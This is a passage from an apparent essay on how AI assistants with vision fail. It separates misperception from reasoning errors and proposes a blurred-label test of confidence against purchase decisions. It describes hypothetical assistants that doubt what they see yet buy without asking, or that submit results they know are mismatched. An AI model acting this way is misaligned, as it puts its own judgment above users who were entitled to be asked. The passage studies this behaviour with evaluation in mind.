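| Misperceives the carton | 1% | 0.3 | Buys without asking |
| Perceives the uncertainty | 30% | 9 | Buys without asking |

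Both assistants lose their users 9 on average. The one that assigned 1% made a reasonable decision from a bad estimate, so it needs better vision or better calibration. The one that assigned 30% had the information it needed and disregarded it. Sharper cameras would make its mistakes rarer, but it would still act despite its doubts.

It is difficult to tell from a model's actions alone whether it misread a scene or reasoned badly about it. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests how models solve interactive visual puzzles, classifies each failure by its first decisive error. The error counts as perception if the model misread an image it already had, and as reasoning if it read the image correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Everything else, such as never obtaining the view it needed, counts as interaction. Of 380 failures by the three strongest models, 152 came from misjudging depth or size,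 which is a failure of perception. In one puzzle, a model asked to rank glasses by how much water they held put the nearest one first because it looked largest.

But the same rules also classify it as a perception error when a model accepts a visible mismatch in its final result. That may usually be right, yet a model that detected the mismatch and submitted the result anyway would look the same. The cause of the errors on EgoBlind's bridge question is uncertain for a similar reason. The models may have failed to recognise the bridge, or they may have recognised it and still accepted the user's assumption. Asking them "What is the user standing on?" would help to show which happened.

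A developer could run a similar test on purchases by gradually blurring the label on a carton. At each stage, the developer would ask the model how confident it is and have it decide whether to buy. If its confidence stays high after the label is unreadable, it isn't detecting that its view is poor. If its confidence falls but it keeps buying, better vision won't solve the problem. The model's reported confidence may not match what drives its decisions, so the developer should also check whether that confidence predicts its errors.

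Most of the failures described here seem to come more from poor perception than from wrong aims, so they should become less common as models improve. Acting despite doubt may not decline in the same way, because it depends on what developers reward. It could also become harder to notice, since people are less likely to check an assistant that is nearly always right.
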